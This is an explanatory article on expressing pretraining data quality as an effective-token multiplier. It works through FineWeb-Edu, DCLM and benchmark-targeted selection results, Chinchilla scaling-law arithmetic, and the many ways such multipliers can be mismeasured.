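# How many unfiltered tokens is one curated token worth? Measuring data quality as an effective-token multiplier

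## What does it mean to say that one curated token is worth several?

A language model learns by predicting text, and it learns faster from some texts than from others. Researchers often express the difference as an exchange rate, saying that one token (a word or a piece of a word) of carefully selected text improves a model as much as several tokens of ordinary text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, gives a typical example. It compares models with 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that were trained on different public web datasets and tested during training. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value, scored 33.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 school and professional subjects, after 38 billion tokens. The model trained on Matrix, the runner-up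 on that exam, reached about the same score after 300 billion.

Dividing 300 by 38 gives 7.9. Penedo and colleagues report almost ten times fewer tokens because they compare with Matrix's final score, at 350 billion tokens, and dividing 350 by 38 gives 9.2. Even for one pair of models and one exam, then, the figure depends on which point on the curve is used. The score is also low, since blind guessing on MMLU earns 25%.

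### From web page to training token

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. The parameters start at random values, and an algorithm adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Most of that text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has been copying web pages since 2007; its crawl of April 2024 alone held 2.7 billion of them, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a long web report on the same project. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted the text from everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2023 and counted 240 trillion tokens. (Counts depend slightly on the software that cuts text into tokens, and the two teams used different software.)

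Raw web text includes menus, advertisements, gibberish and many copies of other pages. Deduplication removes the copies. For FineWeb, the parent dataset of FineWeb-Edu, the team compared pages by their five-word sequences and aimed to keep only one from any group of pages at least 75% alike within the same crawl. It kept copies that appeared in different crawls, because removing them across all 96 crawls had barely improved test scores. Heuristic filters apply fixed rules. One FineWeb rule drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removes short lists and layout fragments. Classifier-based filters use a trained model to score each page. To make FineWeb-Edu, the team had the language model Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, ran it over FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and kept the pages that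 scored 3 or more. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, a retention rate (the share of tokens a filter keeps) of about 9%.

None of this requires a definition of quality. Hugging Face concedes that "high quality" is not very clearly defined and that people cannot always recognize it by reading a document. Teams instead judge a dataset through data ablations, in which they train models that differ only in their data and compare the results. Li and colleagues explain that this control matters because published models also differ in architecture, learning rate and computing budget, so a model may score better for reasons unrelated to its data.

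The comparison can use loss or a benchmark. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not trained on, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as MMLU, usually scored by the percentage of right answers. Loss changes smoothly with more training, so it is useful in small experiments, where benchmark scores may still be no better than guessing. But loss is measured on a particular text, and a model can predict encyclopedia articles well and forum posts badly.

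### The scaling law behind the arithmetic

How much an extra token helps depends on how many the model has already seen. The usual description comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the losses with a formula that people now call the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built with its help:

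L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because natural text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The data exponent, β, matters most for multipliers.

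The constants in the original paper were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the forecasting group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure. It found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. Its fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

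Applying this formula to the model in the opening example shows why multipliers tend to look large. For 1.71 billion parameters, the size penalty is 0.30 regardless of the text. The data penalty is 0.28 at 38 billion tokens and 0.13 at 300 billion, so eight times as much text lowers the predicted loss from 2.39 to 2.25, or about 6%. Halving the data penalty takes 6.7 times as many tokens. Because the loss falls so slowly as tokens are added, a dataset that improves it by a few hundredths can have a large multiplier, and a small error in measuring the loss causes a large error in the multiplier.

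The same formula guides how to split a computing budget between model size and training tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and token count should grow in about equal proportion, and the corrected constants put the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio stays nearly the same across budgets because α and β are nearly equal.

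The constants vary from one fit to another. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a fit to runs on C4, an older filtered web dataset, gave E = 1.87 and a shared exponent of 0.353. The formula also forecasts poorly far outside the range of its data. In tests for *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), its errors grew as the gap in compute widened between the runs used for fitting and the runs to be predicted. Calculations like the ones above are therefore useful for seeing how the quantities are related, but for little else.

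### The definition, and four things it leaves open

The effective-token multiplier is the number of tokens from a stated baseline dataset needed to match the result of one token from the curated dataset. If a model with N parameters reaches the loss L_curated(N, D) after D curated tokens, the multiplier M is the number that satisfies

L_baseline(N, M × D) = L_curated(N, D)

Measuring gains in units of data predates the current interest in filtering. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) asked how much extra data a model trained from scratch would have needed to match a pretrained one, and called this amount the "effective data" transferred by pretraining. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, similarly define a k-fold gain in data efficiency to mean that the weaker training method would need k times more data to reach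 the same loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) rates training recipes in a similar way. These works measure the effect of changing the training method while the text stays fixed. An effective-token multiplier applies the same kind of measure to a change in the text, using a single training method.

The equation gives a value only for a specific baseline, measure, model size N and number of tokens D. Reports of multipliers often leave out at least one of these.

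Matrix, the baseline in the opening example, was itself a public dataset prepared for training. The Decoder's *Research shows that high quality education data is key to AI performance*, a news report on the same project, gives the gain as up to ten times against two other baselines, C4 and Dolma. Even "unfiltered" has no fixed meaning. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects web pages resembling benchmark questions, and reports gains of 4.7 times over unfiltered data and 2.1 times over DCLM-Baseline, the heavily filtered dataset that Li and colleagues built. But the unfiltered data had already passed through the rules of an earlier dataset, RefinedWeb. When Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied their reproduction of those rules to a sample of Common Crawl in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 13% of the tokens remained.

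The choice of measure can change the multiplier just as much. *q0* (2026), a paper on getting more out of a budget of 100 million training tokens, includes reference scores for 100 and 200 million tokens. Doubling the tokens raised accuracy from 56% to 61% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and from 30% to 57% on SciQ, a set of science questions. A better dataset that added five percentage points to each score at 100 million tokens would therefore have a multiplier of 2 on PIQA and, by straight-line interpolation, about 1.2 on SciQ.

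Model size matters because a larger model can make up for less text. Suppose that the baseline text follows the Chinchilla formula with the corrected constants. A model with 1.71 billion parameters then reaches a loss of 2.25 after 300 billion tokens, but a model with 4 billion parameters reaches it after 86 billion. If the smaller model reaches the same loss after 38 billion curated tokens, the apparent multiplier is 7.9 when the baseline model is the same size, but only 2.3 when the baseline model is the larger one, even though the datasets are the same. Model size can also change which dataset gives better results. Mohri and colleagues trained models of many sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better on the full sample than on four of the five filtered versions.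 Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the full sample than on all five, provided they were trained for long enough.

That proviso is the reason to state the number of training tokens as well. A 38-billion-token run uses about 3% of FineWeb-Edu and repeats no pages, apart from copies that deduplication did not remove. A 3-trillion-token run would have to go through the whole dataset more than twice, and a model learns less from a second reading of a page than from a new page of the same quality.

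### Tokens saved, compute saved, text available

The phrase "several times fewer tokens" can refer to three quantities. One is the number of tokens a training run can skip, which is 262 billion in the opening example. The multiplier describes this number directly.

One can also compare training compute. For two models of equal size, the compute ratio is the same as the token ratio because compute is proportional to N × D. The FineWeb-Edu run takes about 3.9 × 10^20 operations and the Matrix run about 3.1 × 10^21. But a developer with only the baseline text could choose a model size other than 1.71 billion parameters. In the hypothetical case above, the baseline text reaches the same loss with the least compute when a 4-billion-parameter model is trained on 86 billion tokens. This takes 5.3 times as much compute as the curated run, rather than 7.9 times. A compute multiplier, the factor by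 which one method cuts the training compute needed to match another's result, normally compares each side at its best split between model size and tokens. The figures of 4.7 and 2.1 above are compute multipliers of this type, not ratios of tokens in models of one size.

Neither ratio includes the compute used for filtering. Running the educational classifier over FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, the standard processors for AI training at the time. Judging by the training times that Li and colleagues list for a model of similar size, training on the 262 billion skipped tokens would have taken about 2,700 hours. Filtering saved compute overall only because many later training runs could use the filtered data.

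FineWeb-Edu lets a developer reach a given score with less text, but its filter discarded 13.7 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, leaving less text to train on. This hardly matters to developers limited by computing power, because there is always more curated text than they can train on. For a developer who has enough chips but is short of text, the discarded tokens count as a loss.

### Why people want a single number

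A single figure makes datasets easier to compare than scores on a dozen benchmarks do. Readers can easily understand a figure like "eight times fewer tokens", and managers can use it to estimate costs.

A reliable multiplier would also help in planning large training runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, and DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion. Mohri and colleagues point out that this falls short even after allowing for repeated passes. If each of its tokens reliably counted for five or six ordinary ones, the dataset would in theory be large enough. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) formalizes the idea by replacing the token count D in the scaling law with an effective count, D × g(Q). Q is a quality score between 0 and 1, and g converts it into a multiplier that is 1 for perfectly clean text and lower for worse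 text.

Forecasters use the multiplier in a similar way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay on how software improvements let developers do more with the same computing power, treats data filtering as one such improvement. Analysts multiply a developer's compute by the efficiency gain to get "effective compute", and use it to compare developers or years. The essay warns that the gain may grow or shrink with the scale of training, in which case no single factor would apply at every scale. Someone estimating when human-written text will run out could likewise multiply the stock of text on the internet, for which Mohri and colleagues cite 200 to 500 trillion tokens, by eight. But that factor would come from a model with 1.71 billion parameters and a score of 33.6% on one exam.

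## How is a multiplier calculated from training runs?

Nobody trains a baseline model at every possible token count, so methods for finding the matching number of baseline tokens differ mainly in how they interpolate between existing baseline runs. Some also extrapolate beyond the longest baseline run, where the largest errors arise.

### Reading across two learning curves

The simplest method needs only a plot of score against training tokens, with one curve for each dataset. A horizontal line at a score both models reach crosses each curve at the number of tokens that model needed to reach it. The multiplier is the baseline's token count divided by the curated dataset's. The figure of 7.9 for FineWeb-Edu was read from a plot this way.

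The vertical distance between the curves is easier to measure, but it is not a multiplier. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, drawn from the same pool of 150 billion, changing only how the text was selected. Models trained on randomly selected text averaged 44.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 47.4% for text selected by the FineWeb-Edu classifier. But every model stopped at 30 billion tokens, so the results don't show how fast the random-selection model would have improved with more. Depending on that rate, the gain of 2.5 percentage points could be worth a fifth more tokens or several times as many.

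A second baseline run at another token count is enough for a rough estimate. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports two such baseline runs. Its selection method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), keeps the tenth of a web dataset that most resembles benchmark questions. A model with about 7 billion parameters averaged 62.3% on ten benchmarks after training on 140 billion of these tokens. On the unfiltered pool, the same model averaged 56.0% after 140 billion tokens and 63.3% after 1.4 trillion, so the multiplier is between 1 and 10.

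The multiplier depends on the assumed shape of the baseline curve between its two known points. The BETR score lies 86% of the way from 56.0 to 63.3. If the baseline score rises by the same amount each time the tokens double, the multiplier is about 7.3. If the score rises in a straight line with the number of tokens, it is 8.8. If the score rises in proportion to the fall in the Chinchilla formula's data penalty, using the corrected exponent, it is 6.3. The last assumption is probably the most realistic, because it allows each doubling of tokens to add less than the one before.

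### Interpolating in a table of baseline runs

With more baseline runs, the calculation depends less on such assumptions. *q0* uses a table of reference losses at eleven token counts between 100 million and 2 billion. The paper's main system, a weighted combination of models trained on 100 million tokens, reached a loss of 3.0034. The table lists 3.0462 at 1 billion tokens and 3.0026 at 1.2 billion. The system's loss is 98% of the way from the first value to the second, which corresponds to 1.196 billion tokens. Dividing by 100 million gives a multiplier of 11.96. The training method changed here and the source of text did not, but the arithmetic would be the same for two datasets.

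Straight-line interpolation slightly overstates the multiplier. A loss curve lies below the straight line between any two of its points, so the baseline reaches a given loss with slightly fewer tokens than interpolation gives. The error is negligible when the points are close together.

A more serious problem arises when the reference score does not rise steadily. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the reference accuracy in *q0* is 48.3% at 1 billion tokens, 47.8% at 1.2 billion and 50.5% at 1.4 billion. A simpler combination of eight models, which the paper uses for comparison, scored 47.81% and received a multiplier of 7.9. This multiplier comes from the first point where the reference curve crosses 47.81%. The curve crosses it twice more, just below and just above 1.2 billion tokens, which would give multipliers of 11.9 and 12.0.

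### Fitting a power law and inverting it

Kotha and Liang replace the table with a smooth curve. They wanted to know how efficiently different training schedules use a small amount of specialised text, such as mathematics or code. They first chose a reference schedule and ran it with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million tokens of that text, keeping the model at 150 million parameters and the total training at 4 billion tokens. To the resulting losses they fitted

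L(D) = a × D^b + c

Here b is negative, and c is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited specialised text. Solving for D gives the number of tokens that the reference schedule would need to reach any loss L:

D = ((L − c) / a)^(1/b)

Kotha and Liang insert the losses of two schedules and divide one result by the other. The constant a cancels. If L₁ is the higher loss, L₂ the lower one, and β stands for −b, the multiplier is

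M = ((L₁ − c) / (L₂ − c))^(1/β)

Only the curve's exponent and floor affect the multiplier. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) applies the same method to machine-written training documents, using the curve 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89 from *Pre-training under infinite compute*. It argues that the choice of curve hardly matters, because the three curves in the earlier paper had nearly the same exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and floors (1.89 to 1.96).

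That is true as long as the losses are far above the floor. For example, with an exponent of 0.23, a hypothetical improvement in loss from 3.75 to 3.55 gives a multiplier of 1.64 if the floor is 1.89 and 1.67 if it is 1.96. But an improvement from 2.10 to 2.05 gives 3.3 with the lower floor and 6.8 with the higher one. Large models on long runs, which are the ones forecasters care about, have losses close to the floor.

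Kotha and Liang avoid extrapolating by staying within the range of their reference runs. The longest of these used 16 times as much specialised text as the runs they were judging.

One can also fit a separate curve to each dataset. If both curves have the same exponent and floor, the multiplier is constant at every token count and equals (B_baseline / B_curated)^(1/β), where each B is the numerator of that curve's data term and β is the shared exponent. Testing whether two datasets share an exponent requires a fit that allows their exponents to differ.

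### From loss to accuracy to compute

Studies of benchmark-targeted selection need a longer route, because they want to compare accuracy and to let each dataset have its best model size. For each dataset, the BETR team trained 53 models, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, on 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* then gets from these runs to a compute multiplier in five steps:

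1. Measure every model's loss on the correct answers to each benchmark, in bits per byte of text, and fit the Chinchilla formula to these losses.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy.
3. For each computing budget, find the model size that gives the lowest validation loss, and predict the accuracy of a model of that size.
4. Average the predictions over the ten benchmarks. The result is one curve of accuracy against compute for each dataset.
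5. Divide the accuracy range into bins. In each bin, divide the compute that the baseline needs by the compute that the selected data needs, and take the mean of these ratios.

Using loss as an intermediate step makes extrapolation easier, because loss changes more smoothly than accuracy. To estimate uncertainty, the team repeated the fitting on 4,000 random resamples of the runs. But the last step averages the ratio along the curve into a single number, which can hide a steady rise or fall.

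In the second step, the team also found that the relation between loss and accuracy varied between datasets, so they had to fit it separately for each one. Two models can therefore have the same loss on the correct answers but different accuracy because they were trained on different text. For such a pair, a multiplier calculated from loss will differ from one calculated from accuracy.

### When token and compute multipliers should agree

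Suppose that quality has a single effect, which is to make every curated token work like k baseline tokens for any model size and any length of training:

L_curated(N, D) = L_baseline(N, k × D)

At a fixed model size, the baseline needs k × D tokens to match D curated ones, so the compute ratio is also k.

The compute multiplier is also k when both developers can choose their model size. A developer with curated text and a computing budget C chooses N and D to minimise L_baseline(N, k × D), subject to 6 × N × D = C. If D′ = k × D, this is the same as minimising L_baseline(N, D′) subject to 6 × N × D′ = k × C. A developer with baseline text and k times the budget has the same problem to solve, so both reach the same loss. This holds at every budget and for any form of L_baseline, not just the Chinchilla formula.

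In the 1.71-billion-parameter example of the previous section, the compute ratio fell to 5.3 because only the baseline developer changed model size. If k is 7.9, the developer using curated data can also switch to 4 billion parameters and train on 10.9 billion tokens. That takes 2.6 × 10^20 operations instead of 3.9 × 10^20, and the ratio returns to 7.9.

A measured difference between the two multipliers is therefore evidence that quality does more, or less, than multiply tokens. In the BETR results, the compute multiplier over unfiltered data is 4.7, while the token multiplier at a fixed 7 billion parameters was estimated above at 6.3 to 8.8. The team used a reworded version of MMLU for the compute analysis, which could explain part of the difference, but leaving MMLU out widens the gap by raising the middle estimate of the token multiplier from 7.3 to 8.1. Random variation between runs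 changes that estimate by only about 10%.

The comparison still has weak points. The fixed-size figure depends on two baseline runs. The 4.7 is an average over budgets of 10^19 to 10^22 operations, while the longest fixed-size run used 6 × 10^22. A multiplier that grows with scale would explain the difference, but then there would be no single k either.

The substitution also implies that if the best baseline model always has the same number of tokens per parameter, the best model on curated text has k times fewer. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that every dataset had its optimum at about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no difference larger than the uncertainty. A k of 4.7 would have put the BETR optimum between 2 and 3. However, Besiroglu and colleagues mention work from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that found a lower optimal ratio on better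 text. The BETR test is also imperfect, because the team located each optimum using loss on the dataset's own text, and the optimum for benchmark accuracy might be different.

### What a loss gap of 0.02 is worth

Researchers often report a small difference in loss and leave readers to judge its importance. The Chinchilla formula can convert it. Suppose that a curated dataset gives a loss 0.02 lower than the baseline does, on the same held-out text, with the same model size and the same number of tokens. The terms for irreducible loss and model size cancel, and the multiplier M satisfies

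B / (M × D)^β = B / D^β − 0.02

which gives

M = (1 − 0.02 × D^β / B)^(−1/β)

The original Chinchilla paper reported B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these values, the data penalty at 1 trillion tokens is 0.179. The baseline has to lower it by 0.02, or 11%, which takes about 1.5 times as many tokens. At 10 trillion tokens the penalty is 0.094, so the same 0.02 is a 21% reduction and the multiplier rises to about 2.35.

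If the loss gap stays the same as training gets longer, the multiplier is growing. With a constant multiplier of 1.5, the gap would fall from 0.02 at 1 trillion tokens to about 0.01 at 10 trillion, so the advantage would appear to shrink.

These results depend heavily on the constants. The table repeats the calculation with four sets of them, all from fits to the same experiments.

| Constants | B | β | M at 100 billion tokens | M at 1 trillion | M at 10 trillion |
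|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, as printed | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.35 |
| Original paper, before rounding | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, main fit | 2,085 | 0.3658 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with five outliers | 12,530 | 0.452 | 1.4 | 3.4 | none |

The unrounded exponent comes from comments in the source file of the original paper. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that rounding it from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The last two rows differ only in whether the fit includes five runs that had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and ended with unusually high losses. With those runs included, the entire remaining data penalty at 10 trillion tokens is 0.017. That is less than the gap of 0.02, so according to this fit no amount of baseline text could match the curated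 dataset.

The four rows nearly agree at 100 billion tokens, which is within the range of the original experiments. Those experiments went up to 500 billion tokens, and the last column is for 20 times that many.

Small errors in the loss also cause large errors in the multiplier at that distance. With the main refit at 10 trillion tokens, a loss gap of 0.01 gives a multiplier of 2.4, 0.02 gives 8.7, and 0.03 gives more than 100.

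For two years, the constants appeared more certain than they were. Besiroglu and colleagues then found that the original confidence interval for the exponent governing the best model size, which depends on β, was about 50 times too narrow. An interval that narrow would have required around 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the same published figure with a different technique and also found a wider interval, more than 40 times as wide as the original.

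The difficulty extends beyond Chinchilla. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) refitted four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the alternative estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure stopped short of the best fit. But in an artificial example, even the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one differed by a factor of 75.

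A compute multiplier is a ratio between two such curves. Errors that affect both curves in the same way will partly cancel, so the multiplier may be more reliable than either curve alone. That is not a safe assumption for a multiplier of 2 or 5 extrapolated far beyond the data.

### Errors in the runs themselves

However well the formula fits, a comparison is fair only if both models' losses are measured on the same text. The most basic mistake is to measure each model's loss on its own training text, because some text is easier to predict. A model trained on endless copies of one sentence would soon have almost no loss, but it would have learned nothing useful. Filtering can have a milder effect of the same kind. The BETR paper fitted the Chinchilla formula to each dataset's loss on held-out text of the same kind as that dataset. The irreducible loss was about 1.69 for one unfiltered web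 dataset and 1.29 for the 3% of it that ranked highest. That difference of 0.40 is 20 times the gap in the worked example, and it mostly reflects how predictable the selected pages are. Even when both models are measured on the same text, the choice of that text can favour one filter over another.

Checkpoints saved partway through a run cause a subtler error. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which makes the loss fall quickly, so a model saved midway has a higher loss than one that finished training on the same number of tokens. Kotha and Liang warn that a scaling law fitted to such checkpoints will be wrong. The FineWeb-Edu example has the same weakness, because its score came from early in training and the matching Matrix score came from near the end. If the learning rate fell during those runs, a FineWeb-Edu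 model that finished training at 38 billion tokens would have scored higher, so 7.9 is too low. Comparing a finished curated run with an unfinished baseline run makes the multiplier too high instead.

In one of Kotha and Liang's experiments, lowering the learning rate only during the last tenth of training, rather than throughout, raised data efficiency on the same mathematical text by a factor of 28. The schedule mattered more than usual because all of the mathematics came at the end of training, but this gain is still larger than most of those that people attribute to filtering. The safest remedy is to train a separate model to completion for every token count. The BETR team did this and used only final checkpoints in its fits.

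A multiplier read from scores near chance or near the maximum means little, because the learning curve is almost flat there. After 140 billion unfiltered tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model in the BETR study scored 27.4% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. At that level, one cannot tell how many tokens a two-point gain is worth. The team therefore reworded MMLU for its scaling analysis. The reworded test measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer, instead of asking it to pick a letter, and accuracy on it rises smoothly as loss falls. Near the maximum, the same model scored 94.0% on the science questions of SciQ after 140 billion unfiltered tokens and only 94.5% after 1.4 trillion.

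Random variation matters most where curves are flat. Two runs on the same data differ slightly, because they start from different random parameters and read the text in a different order. The BETR team trained ten such models and published the spread for each benchmark. Dividing the standard deviation by the number of points that the baseline gains from ten times as many tokens shows what the spread does to a multiplier:

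- On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the standard deviation is 0.18 points and the baseline gains 4.4. A run that is lucky by one standard deviation has a multiplier about 10% too high.
- On WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, the figures are 1.15 and 4.8, and the multiplier is 1.7 times too high.
- On SciQ they are 0.32 and 0.5, and it is more than 4 times too high.

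Averaging over all ten benchmarks brings the error back down to about 8%. Luck in the baseline runs adds to these errors.

A benchmark with few questions also has sampling error. The accuracies in *q0* have standard errors of about one percentage point. Lowering the ARC-Easy score discussed earlier by one point gives a multiplier of 7.1, and raising it by one point gives 12.8.

Finally, the models may differ in more than their data. The reference table in *q0* takes the best result from three model sizes at each token count, while the system being tested combines the predictions of many models with 1.8 billion parameters each. This is reasonable for a paper about training methods, where the goal is to measure what a whole recipe achieves with a fixed amount of text. If two datasets were compared this way, the multiplier would also include gains from the larger model, the combined predictions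 and the training schedule. Comparisons of published models have the same problem.

Identical models can benefit unequally if one dataset contains more copies of the test questions. When the BETR team removed passages that overlapped with the tests from its web pool, the model's average score fell from 62.5% to 62.3%. At the unfiltered baseline's rate of improvement, that 0.2-point difference is equivalent to about 6% more tokens.

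## How much do filtered web datasets gain in controlled comparisons?

In comparisons that cover several benchmarks and change only the training text, models trained on the best filtered web datasets match those trained on lightly cleaned web text with roughly two to five times less compute. The reduction relative to earlier filtered datasets is usually smaller, about 1.3 to 2.5 times. Reported reductions of 6 to 10 times come from single benchmarks or from models that differ in more than their training text.

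### FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb-Edu keeps the roughly 9% of FineWeb that a classifier, trained to imitate grades from Llama 3 70B, rated as educational. Penedo and colleagues prompted Llama to add up points for separate criteria and to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. The classifier used an existing embedding model to turn each page into numbers that represent its meaning, and a linear regression to predict the grade from those numbers. The team fitted the regression to 410,000 of the 460,000 grades and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed pages and false alarms, was 82% for identifying pages that deserved a 3 or more, the cutoff for keeping a page.

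The team also chose the cut-off of 3 because, of the several it compared in experiments, 3 gave the best compromise between tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, and other tests, such as HellaSwag. The team had therefore tuned the filter using some of the benchmarks that later showed the gain.

For the main comparison, the team trained two identical models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and the other from FineWeb-Edu. With FineWeb-Edu, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC's school science questions. The average across all eight benchmarks improved by only about 2%.

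The claim that FineWeb-Edu needs almost ten times fewer tokens, a ratio that comes to 7.9 at matching scores, uses Matrix as its baseline, not FineWeb. The multiplier over FineWeb, the text that the filter started from, must be larger on this exam. FineWeb's model scored 33% after 350 billion tokens, while FineWeb-Edu's model scored 33.6% after 38 billion, so the multiplier is at least 9.2. Random variation makes that bound uncertain, because both models scored less than nine points above guessing.

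### DCLM: one recipe, many datasets

DataComp for Language Models (DCLM) is a competition in which entrants may change only the training text. Li and colleagues provide a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the training code, fixed settings for each of five scales, and 53 test tasks. The scales range from a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens. The main score, Core, averages results on 22 of the tasks, rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100.

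The team ran 416 experiments and used the results to assemble DCLM-Baseline, a dataset for entrants to beat. One set of experiments compared filters that use a model to judge pages. The team applied each filter to its reproduction of RefinedWeb, which had already been filtered with rules against spam and repetition, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens from each resulting dataset.

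| Filter | How it selects pages | Core |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the RefinedWeb steps | | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Keeps the 20% of pages that other pages are most likely to link to | 26.1 |
| SemDedup | Removes pages with similar content | 27.1 |
| Classifier on embeddings | Scores a numerical summary of each page | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | Asks a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Keeps pages that a small language model predicts easily | 29.0 |
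| Top-k average logits | Keeps pages where a small model is confident that the right word is among a few candidates | 29.2 |
| fastText | Scores the page's words and pairs of neighbouring words | 30.2 |

Three of the seven filters did worse than no further filtering. Li and colleagues could not study random variation between runs in depth, so the gaps of 0.3 and 0.4 points may be due to chance, but PageRank's 1.4-point loss is less likely to be. The best filter, fastText, is a simple classifier that uses no information about word order beyond adjacent pairs.

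The classifier's success depended on the examples of good text used to train it. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half these positive examples. Earlier projects had taken their positive examples from Wikipedia, books or pages linked on Reddit. Li and colleagues instead used instructions with answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and popular posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, this choice gave a Core score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia and 37.5 for a mixture of Wikipedia, linked pages and books. The classifier type and the retention rate were the same each time.

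The team built DCLM-Baseline from the top 10% of pages because that worked better than keeping 15% (a Core score of 39.8) or 20% (38.7). When the team replaced a third of the training mix with sources traditionally added to web text (Wikipedia, books, code, research papers and Stack Exchange questions), the Core score rose by 2.2 points for C4 but fell by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline.

Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the gains. A model trained without the passages that overlapped with MMLU scored 52.7% on the exam, compared with 51.8% for the model trained with them.

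### "6.6 times less compute than Llama 3 8B"

DCLM's best-known figure comes from a larger run, separate from these experiments. The paper's abstract reports that this run performed similarly to Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute, where compute is measured as parameters times tokens. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, while the DCLM model has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. The ratio of tokens alone is 5.8.

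The two models differ in more than their training text. For the larger run, Li and colleagues added code and mathematics to DCLM-Baseline. For the cool-down, the final phase in which the learning rate falls, they changed the mix to 70% web text from a stricter filter and 30% mathematics. They ran this phase twice, for 200 and 270 billion tokens, and averaged the parameters of the two resulting models. They then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens so that it could handle longer documents. Meta used its own training recipe and has described its training text only in outline. The comparison is therefore between two complete development efforts, and nobody can isolate the filter's contribution.

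Meta's text was not an unfiltered baseline either. According to Penedo and colleagues, Meta had also used a classifier trained on a language model's grades to find educational pages.

The models also reached different scores. Llama 3 8B scores 66.2% on MMLU, compared with 63.7% for the DCLM model. Llama also leads on Core, by 57.6 to 57.1, and on the average of all 53 tasks, by 46.3 to 45.4. DCLM's MMLU score rose from 50.8% in a run on 276 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline to 63.7% in the final model, or about 4 points for each doubling of tokens. At that rate, Llama's 2.5-point lead on MMLU is worth about 1.5 times as many tokens. Correcting for it lowers the compute ratio from 6.6 to roughly 4.3. The correction should probably be larger, because each doubling tends to add fewer points than the one before.

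Llama's long training also inflates the ratio. Llama 3 8B was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with about 370 for the DCLM model and about 20 for compute-optimal training. Developers train small models this long because they cost less to run afterwards, although the last trillions of tokens improve them very little. The Chinchilla formula with the corrected constants predicts that going from 2.6 to 15 trillion tokens lowers the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model by only about 0.03. A modest improvement from any source, including the mathematics in the cool-down, can therefore look like a several-fold saving in tokens when compared with Llama.

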